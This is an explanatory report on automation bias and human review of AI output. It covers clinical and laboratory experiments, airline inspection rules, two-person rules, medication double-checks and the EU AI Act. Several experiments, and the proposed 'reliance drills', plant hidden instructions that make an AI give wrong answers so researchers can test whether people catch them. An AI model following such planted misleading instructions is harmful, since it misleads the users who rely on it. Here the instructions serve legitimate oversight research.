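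Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later studied how radiologists read the same set of cancer images in two settings. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers when the images appeared among ordinary clinical work, and 12% when they appeared in a session where cancers were common. Because the images were the same, the study ruled out the possibility that the rare targets were just harder to see.

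People also tend to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A caseworker who regularly finds wrong dates in AI drafts may therefore stay alert to dates but miss the first invented statute.

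Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct their last response. If haste is the cause, an undo button would help. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. An undo button would do little to correct misses of that kind.

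### Wrong advice from AI

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed how far suggestions attributed to AI can shift expert judgment. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

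The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when what they believed was an AI's suggestion was right, and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and the error rate of the suggestions doesn't reflect that of any real product.

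Trials with language models have since found smaller but still substantial losses. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% with clean recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

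That average covers all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases that the researchers didn't alter, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice on every case, so part of the loss may come from the physicians not having good advice on those three. The trial can't show whether they did worse than they would have without AI.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested people with and without AI on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. In the first study, 359 people tried seven puzzles, and two thirds of them could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right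 answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time.

People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

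The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and the faulty AI gave the wrong answer that usually tempts people, so many who followed it would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in the success rate from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the AI had no effect on the puzzles where people ignored it, their success rate on the others fell by about 27 points.

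Access to the AI also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision support system were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it wasn't, but their confidence did not vary with whether the suggestion was correct. An office therefore shouldn't rely on reviewers' confidence alone to choose which approvals to re-examine. Confidence was still somewhat informative in a later study by Shaw and Nave, where 10 more points of confidence were associated with 22% higher odds of being right.

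Doctors did better in a study where they answered before seeing the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw the response of an AI assistant called CORA and the sources it cited, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

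CORA's mistakes in this study were its own. It was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician's final answer was right in 31 of those, a detection rate of 34% calculated from the published counts. In 44 of the 61 misses, the physician hadn't known the answer either. In the other 17, the physician had been right but deferred to CORA.

| Experiment | Who was checking | Wrong outputs caught |
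|---|---|---|
| Skitka, unannounced events | Students | 59% |
| Skitka, wrong instructions | Students | 35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Least experienced radiologists | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Most experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Shaw and Nave, first study | People who consulted the AI | 20% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians | 34% |

These percentages depend on how hard the tasks were, and the automated systems in most of the experiments made errors far more often than a good commercial system does.

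Two other studies have reassuring results, but neither shows what share of an AI's errors people catch. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so 7% isn't the share of its errors that went uncaught. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its mistakes they would have caught.

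### Rejecting good advice

The dermatology physicians also rejected a lot of correct advice. CORA was right in 644 decisions, but the physician's final answer was still wrong in 67 of them. In 61 of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it. The group therefore missed 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice, compared with 17 by giving in to bad advice.

As a result, the physicians did better with CORA than without it but worse than CORA alone, which was right 87.5% of the time. The checking rule explains why. If checks are free and all mistakes are equally costly, the rule says that a check improves on the AI alone only if it corrects more outputs than it spoils, or

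*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

For the physicians, the left side was 0.125 × 0.34, or about 4 percentage points, and the right side was 0.875 × 0.104, or about 9. They would have had to catch about 73% of CORA's errors to break even. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI makes fewer errors. If the error rate is 2%, people who catch 70% of errors break even only if they overturn no more than about 1.4% of good outputs.

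In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle of climb, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still have to monitor the launch closely.

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for reluctance to use a good automated system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to causes such as overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust of the system after earlier errors. In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty physicians diagnosed cases. Those with access to a language model did not do significantly better than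 those with conventional resources, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group. Physicians with access to the model may have ignored its good suggestions out of aversion, or they may not have known how to get them.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many fields, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains.

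The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A person who knows the subject better than the AI can tell which of its answers to reject, while someone who knows less is mostly guessing and may do best to accept them all.

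Work since 2024 has strengthened the case for giving doctors AI but hasn't shown that they reliably improve on it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two more randomised trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which doctors with a language model did better than doctors with conventional resources but didn't clearly beat the model alone in either trial. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models that found possible benefits in some tasks but high uncertainty overall.

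How much people know about AI also affects how they use it. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a national-security scenario, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore move staff from too little reliance to too much, although the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. Participants were also members of the public, and officers might behave differently.

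### Remedies

Explanations of a system's answers, the most obvious remedy, have often failed to help people catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce this loss.

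Citations can make matters worse. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer, whatever they thought of the answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it. The groups are small, and the sources weren't assigned at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see support for CORA's. Citations helped when the physician was wrong and CORA was right, with 77% switching if they saw support and 34% if they didn't.

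Another approach is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. The physicians in that study all did so and still gave up a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether the order helped. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, AI improved on conventional resources both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. The evidence that answering first works as a safeguard is therefore modest. But it does let an office that records first answers calculate how often its staff catch errors and how often they reject good advice.

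Warnings work better if they distinguish one case from another. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's group added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid for half of the participants, with no measurable effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a recent trial of a more informative warning with 72 AI-trained physicians. Three of ChatGPT's six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different developers rated each recommendation, and the display showed the average of their ratings.

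Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the similar trial from 2025, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may recover about half the loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The result doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The warning is also an automated output that physicians rely on, and its light will wrongly be green if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake.

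Training has reduced one kind of error, following an automated aid's wrong instructions. Skitka's second experiment compared students told that they could verify the aid's instructions, students told that they must, and students who also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. No form of training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, perhaps because it is harder to keep looking for such events than to distrust an instruction.

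Money and immediate feedback have a larger effect. In their third study, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and showed them at once whether they had been right. These participants rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and the success rate on those puzzles rose from 31% to 46%. Without AI, the same incentives and feedback raised success from 42% to 64%, so even well-motivated people did about 18 points worse with a faulty AI than with none. Feedback is also scarce in ordinary work, since a caseworker rarely learns that an approved draft was wrong.

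At airports, threat image projection software inserts a picture of a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Officers then learn that they caught a fictional threat or that they missed one. The fictional threats also make targets more common and let managers measure each officer's detection rate.

Laboratory tests of similar methods have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and adding common targets to the search. The only change that worked was inserting bursts of trials where targets were common and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, which are inserted cases with a known answer, and found that screening with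 them detected no more cancers than screening by two people. Services that already employ two readers would gain little from catch trials, but a single reader might still benefit.

Rewards can also help people find rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. But when rarer targets earned more, frequency had a stronger effect than reward.

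Hunter and colleagues propose applying the same idea to AI at work through reliance drills, in which an organisation secretly impairs its AI system for a short time and sees who notices. A manager could edit an answer by hand or give the system a hidden instruction to mislead the user. In their example, a hidden instruction makes a language model name the wrong heart defect when answering a question it normally gets right. Staff who report the mistake pass, and those who don't might first get a warning, then a course on staying vigilant. If many people fail, the organisation could redesign the work or withdraw the AI.

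Companies already test employees in a similar way with fake scam emails, but a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a fake email. The proposal therefore requires investigators to weigh the risk beforehand, avoid emergencies and correct any harm afterwards. In nuclear command, where a misleading output is always too dangerous, drills would have to take place in a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues also warn that staff might become anxious, reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors.

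Reliance drills remain a proposal. The trials that planted errors for volunteers to catch show that the method can reveal over-reliance, but not that repeated drills make people better at their jobs. An organisation that tries the drills should also plant correct outputs that look suspicious, since otherwise its staff could pass every drill by rejecting everything.

### Conditions under which checking works

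A checker needs evidence that doesn't come from the system. The students in the flight simulations had gauges that were always right, and those working unaided used them almost perfectly. The dermatologists had only their own knowledge and the sources that CORA had selected. The evidence also has to be easy to consult, because people tend to rely on an AI more when checking it takes more effort. In the benefits office, linking each finding in a draft to the supporting page of the claimant's file would reduce that effort, though it wouldn't reveal what the draft left out.

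Time pressure can make people less accurate without making them defer to AI more often. In their second study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the limit cut the success rate from 47% to 33%. But participants with the limit followed the AI's wrong answers about as often as those with unlimited time (72% and 75%). In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the frequency of harmful reversals likewise stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. Hurried people in these studies were less able to work out the right answer themselves, so more time helps mainly when the checker has the skill to use it.

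Skilled people catch more AI errors but still miss many. The most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but still missed over half. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, a higher level of training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though this estimate is very uncertain because the study was so small. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short reasoning test also followed fewer wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more followed more of them. Organizations commonly have junior staff check the AI and senior staff handle exceptions, which gives the job of finding errors to the people most likely to miss them.

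Errors also have to be frequent enough to hold the checker's attention. Triage reduces cost and also makes errors more frequent in the drafts a checker reads. In the benefits example, a caseworker who reads the flagged pile finds an error in about one draft in 25 instead of one in 200. But frequency isn't enough by itself. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment missed most errors even when 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

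The office could make errors even more common by planting some. If it added 100 wrong drafts to the 1,000 that the software flagged, and withdrew them before they reached a claimant, checking them would cost 2,000 dollars at 20 dollars each. If caseworkers caught 70 of the 100, the office would also learn that their detection rate is about 70%, give or take 9 points. But caseworkers might become too suspicious. If they began to overturn 2% of the 960 good drafts instead of 1%, the extra mistakes would cost about 9,600 dollars. Each additional percentage point of detection saves 2,000 dollars, so the detection rate would have to rise from 70% to about 76% to cover both costs. Evans and colleagues found that detection rose by 18 points when cancers became common, but their radiologists were looking for a single disease, while an AI makes many kinds of mistakes.

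## Named checkers and second checkers in organisations

Telling Skitka's students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors. Organisations where a mistake can kill people usually go further and write down which items need a check, who may and may not do it, what the checker's signature certifies and who can overrule the checker. The rules for US airlines are unusually detailed.

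### Required inspections in airline maintenance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, set up the system in 1964. Accident investigations and surveillance had revealed weaknesses in some airlines' maintenance, according to the FAA's guidance on the rules, *Air Carrier Maintenance Programs* (2016). Section 121.369 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, requires each airline to list in its manual the maintenance jobs that somebody must inspect, known as required inspection items. The list must include every job that could endanger a flight if a mechanic did it badly or used the wrong part. The FAA's original guidance, *Continuous Airworthiness Program* (1964), gave examples such as adjusting flight controls, repairing major structural parts and installing engines.

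Each airline has to draw up its own list of required inspections, because manufacturers' manuals don't contain one. The FAA suggests starting with any task where a mistake could endanger the aircraft and then looking for a reason to leave it off. A task can be left off if a mandatory test simulates the item's operation and would reveal the fault, if the aircraft could lawfully fly with the item out of action, or if the work takes place in a workshop and not on the aircraft. The FAA advises listing specific tasks rather than entire systems.

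A benefits office could sort its AI drafts similarly. Software can check a payment by recalculating it, so a second person adds little there. No such test exists for a finding that a claimant left a job voluntarily, and a wrong finding could cost the claimant the whole benefit.

Under section 121.371, inspectors need the appropriate certificate, training and authorisation, and must be under the control of an inspection unit while inspecting. The airline must keep a current list of inspectors by name, job title and the inspections each may perform, and tell each of them in writing what their authority covers.

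Nobody may inspect work they did themselves. A mechanic who fitted a part backwards after misreading the instructions will probably misread them again, and one who remembers tightening a bolt is likely to think it looks tight. The mechanic also has an interest in the job being finished. An airline that does both maintenance and required inspections must separate the two functions below the level of the manager responsible for both. It doesn't need separate departments, so a small operator can comply. An office that asked its AI system to review drafts the system had written would not meet this standard.

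An inspector who rejects a repair may delay a full aircraft, so the rules limit who can overrule the decision. Only a supervisor in the inspection unit or the manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and repairs can do so, not a manager responsible only for repairs. AIN's *FAA Clarifies Continued Airworthiness Inspection Provisions* (2022) describes a notice that also requires anyone with this power to have suitable experience and qualifications, and to be listed in the operator's approved specifications. Advisors in Poland's employment services had no comparable protection when managers discouraged overrides.

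Before the aircraft flies again, an authorised mechanic signs a release that certifies four things:

- The work followed the airline's manual.
- An authorised person inspected every item that required inspection and found the work satisfactory.
- No known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy.
- As far as this work is concerned, the aircraft is safe to operate.

The person who signs an aircraft's maintenance release certifies that an authorised inspector carried out the inspections, but doesn't have to repeat them. The pilot can then rely on the release. Under the release's wording, the signature doesn't cover hidden faults in parts that nobody touched. Deliberately falsifying a maintenance record is a crime, and the airline keeps primary responsibility for the aircraft even when a contractor does the work.

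AIN reports that the FAA reviewed a sample of operators and found that many of their manuals gave general policy where the rules require a method of inspection. The FAA blamed subjective guidance and poor inspector training, among other causes. To catch such problems, Section 121.373 requires each airline to monitor whether its inspection programme works and to correct it if it doesn't.

### Acts that need two people

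Some organisations don't let one person complete a dangerous act alone. The US armed forces' two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. In Minuteman missile control centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards mainly against deliberate misuse, so it works even if the second officer is no better at the job than the first.

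Banks use a milder version called maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, approves it. The software stops makers from approving payments they entered. This makes fraud harder, because a thief needs an accomplice, and gives the bank a chance to catch typing errors. Similar rules now apply to AI. The EU requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, and some companies require senior engineers to approve AI-written code.

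### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose a caseworker misses 30% of wrong drafts. If a supervisor then checks independently and also misses 30%, an error goes out only when both miss it, which happens for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong drafts. If 200 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, the caseworker alone would let 60 through, and the two together would let 18 through.

Even so, the second check may not be worth its cost. After the caseworker's check, only about 0.6% of the approved drafts are wrong, which is below the break-even rate of 0.85% in the earlier example. Checking a draft again would prevent about 21.50 dollars of loss on average and cost about 30 dollars, including the harm from good drafts that the supervisor overturns. With other costs unchanged, a second check of every draft would pay for itself only if an uncaught error cost at least about 7,000 dollars, instead of 5,000. This supports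 the airlines' approach of reserving required inspections for a list of serious items.

The 9% figure also assumes that neither person relaxes because of the other. If each catches only 45%, together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. The second checker then adds nothing, and the office pays for two checks to get the result of one careful one. In general, if a person working alone catches a share *d* of errors, a pair is no improvement once each member's detection rate falls to

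1 − √(1 − *d*).

If two people would each catch 90% alone, pairing them stops helping once each person's detection rate falls to about 68%. That is a fall of about a quarter, compared with about a third for people who start at 70%, so good checkers have less room to slacken.

Two careful people can also miss the same errors because they use the same source. Suppose a fifth of the errors concern documents that the AI's summary leaves out, and both checkers read only the summary. Each still catches 70% of all errors, which means 87.5% of the ones that a reader of the summary could notice. Together they miss all the hidden errors and a few of the others:

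0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.2125.

Together, the two checkers miss about 21% of errors instead of 9%, and a third reader of the summary would lower this only to about 20%. If the supervisor opened the original file instead, and still caught 70% of both kinds of error, the share missed would fall back to 9%.

Airline rules deal with the same problem on twin-engine aircraft that fly long routes far from an airport. A second engine gives little protection if a mechanic has made the same mistake on both. Airlines may not normally service both copies of a critical system during one maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they must use different technicians, or have a second qualified person directly supervise a technician who does both jobs. A qualified person must then test the result.

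Checkers can share a false belief as well as a faulty source. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about 8 million dollars in interest to Revlon's lenders but instead sent them almost 900 million. One employee entered the payment, another checked it and a manager approved it. All three believed that filling in one field would keep the loan principal inside the bank, but the software required three fields.

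### Experiments on pairs

Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether crews resist automation bias better than individuals. Skitka's report to NASA describes the comparison, which was part of the experiment with 144 students. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew the simulated plane and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

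Across all conditions, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either number. Nobody recorded how often each student looked at the instruments, so the experiment can't show whether the pairs looked less or missed the same things.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could check each diagnosis by opening two raw readings. They also had to order chemicals and exchange coolant. Some participants were solely responsible for the checks. Others had a partner who monitored the same system at another desk, and they knew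 that a check by either person would count for both.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85. Each pair covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone. A pair therefore made about 169 checks, 44 of which duplicated the partner's. With so few participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from adding a second person, but the benefit was at most a small part of what simple arithmetic would predict. Over time, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the gap widened.

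Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested a remedy in two further experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. Those who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs then did better than individuals.

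If partners missed failures independently, a 25% drop would cancel a pair's advantage only when a person working alone caught at least 89% of failures. The volunteers may have been that good alone, or partners may have tended to miss the same failures. Individual feedback helped in either case, but participants were expecting it within a single session. Staff might respond less after months of routine approvals.

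### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades. Before giving certain drugs, a nurse asks a colleague to confirm details such as the drug, dose and patient. The check is independent if the colleague works from the prescription and the prepared drug without hearing the expected answer. If the nurse says something like "this is five milligrams of morphine" and the colleague agrees, the check is primed.

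Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three as good. One of these, which observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to less than half the odds of an error. Another found no significant association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

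The largest trial in the review, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it, or one fewer error for about every 1,160 double checks. But the researchers relied on charts and incident reports and probably missed most errors, since Koyama and colleagues cite other work that found errors in 20% to 25% of doses.

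In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, a third of those assigned to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those assigned to a single check, but this difference was not statistically significant. All the double-checkers noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin than with the sedative in the other group.

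In a later study at a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and explained each step. Nurses completed some kind of double check for 93.5% of them, but only 36, or 1%, were independent. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high partly because they include departures from hospital procedure. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the study found no clear benefit from compulsory checks as nurses carried them out. There were too few independent checks to test their effect.

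Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 among the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Only seven of these voluntary checks were independent, so independence doesn't explain the result. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure, and a colleague may look harder when answering a real question than when completing a formality. Nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in other ways, which the study could only partly adjust for.

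A double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this used about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, accepts that Koyama and colleagues exposed a shortage of good studies but argues that hospitals should keep using independent double checks judiciously. The evidence is consistent with that position, because most of the studies tested something weaker than an independent double check. It gives much less support to a rule that requires two signatures for most doses.

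### When more checkers make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can make a facility less secure.

The argument is partly about common-mode errors, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In 1989 an engine exploded in the tail of a United Airlines DC-10, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. Any guard could also be a traitor. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. If each guard had a one in a thousand chance of being willing to help a thief, a force of 50 would have about a 5% chance of including at least one who was willing, and a force of 100 about 10%.

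Sagan also warned of social shirking, much the same as social loafing. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. The same pattern appears if checkers start at a detection rate of 70% and lose 15 percentage points for each person added.

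| Number of checkers | Errors missed if nobody slackens | Each person's detection rate with slackening | Errors missed with slackening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 55% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 40% | 22% |
| 4 | 1% | 25% | 32% |

Sagan's remaining concern was overcompensation, or taking more risks because a backup exists. A benefits office might let its AI system draft harder cases because two people will read each draft. If the readers are no better at catching errors than before, more errors could go out even though each draft gets more attention.

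The replies differed on how widely the argument applies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards don't behave like independent machine parts. He thought the same issues arise wherever an organisation decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to assess the risks of an attack. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

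A simulation can show that adding guards could backfire under certain assumptions, but not how often it does. The experiments on pairs provide direct evidence of shirking among people who check an AI's output, but they don't show that a pair does worse than one person. The danger from insiders depends on what a checker has the power to do. A second reader adds little risk of fraud if they can only send a draft back, but more if they can also change the payment.

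### Keeping a second check from becoming a formality

A record that two people checked something gives little information about what either of them did. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation of giving opioids safely, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, the step they performed most often. Koyama and colleagues describe a children's hospital where nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Calculating a dose again takes more work than glancing at a label, and it can expose an error that the label would not.

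*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of the obstacles, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. More training would help only with the last. A supervisor in the benefits office who has to approve 200 drafts a day faces similar obstacles. Requiring a second check on fewer drafts would help more than another reminder.

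Differences in rank can also make a check less reliable. Koyama and colleagues note that junior nurses may not correct a senior colleague's mistake, and observers in the simulation with 43 pairs saw this happen. In the benefits office, the junior person could record an answer before seeing the senior person's. The supervisor could also read the claimant's file and reach a provisional decision before seeing whether the caseworker approved the draft. This takes more work than countersigning, so the office might do it only for decisions that would stop someone's income.

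For other drafts, the office could make the caseworker responsible for checking only the facts and the supervisor only the law. If each catches 70% of the errors in their own part, 30% of all errors get through. About the same share gets through if both people check everything but become less careful and catch only 45% each, which takes about twice as much work.

When two people check the same drafts independently, an organisation can also use their results to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the caseworker finds 60 errors in a sample, the supervisor finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The supervisor found half of the errors the caseworker found, which suggests that the supervisor found about half of all the errors. The sample would then contain about 100 errors. Together they found 80 different ones, so about 20 remain. The estimate will be too low if the caseworker tells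 the supervisor where to look, or if both rely on the same faulty summary, because the larger overlap will make them seem more thorough than they are.

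## Laws that say who must check an AI's output

US airlines must list the jobs that need an inspector and name the people who may inspect them. Laws on AI are mostly less specific. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must build certain systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations that use those systems must appoint the overseers. The Act requires people to check every result before anyone acts on it, but only for one kind of output. Under data-protection law, the test is whether a person took any real part in the decision.

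### Designers and users under the EU AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its requirements concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of regulated products such as medical devices. If the benefits office were in Europe, its system would probably be high-risk.

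The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

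- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and must suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

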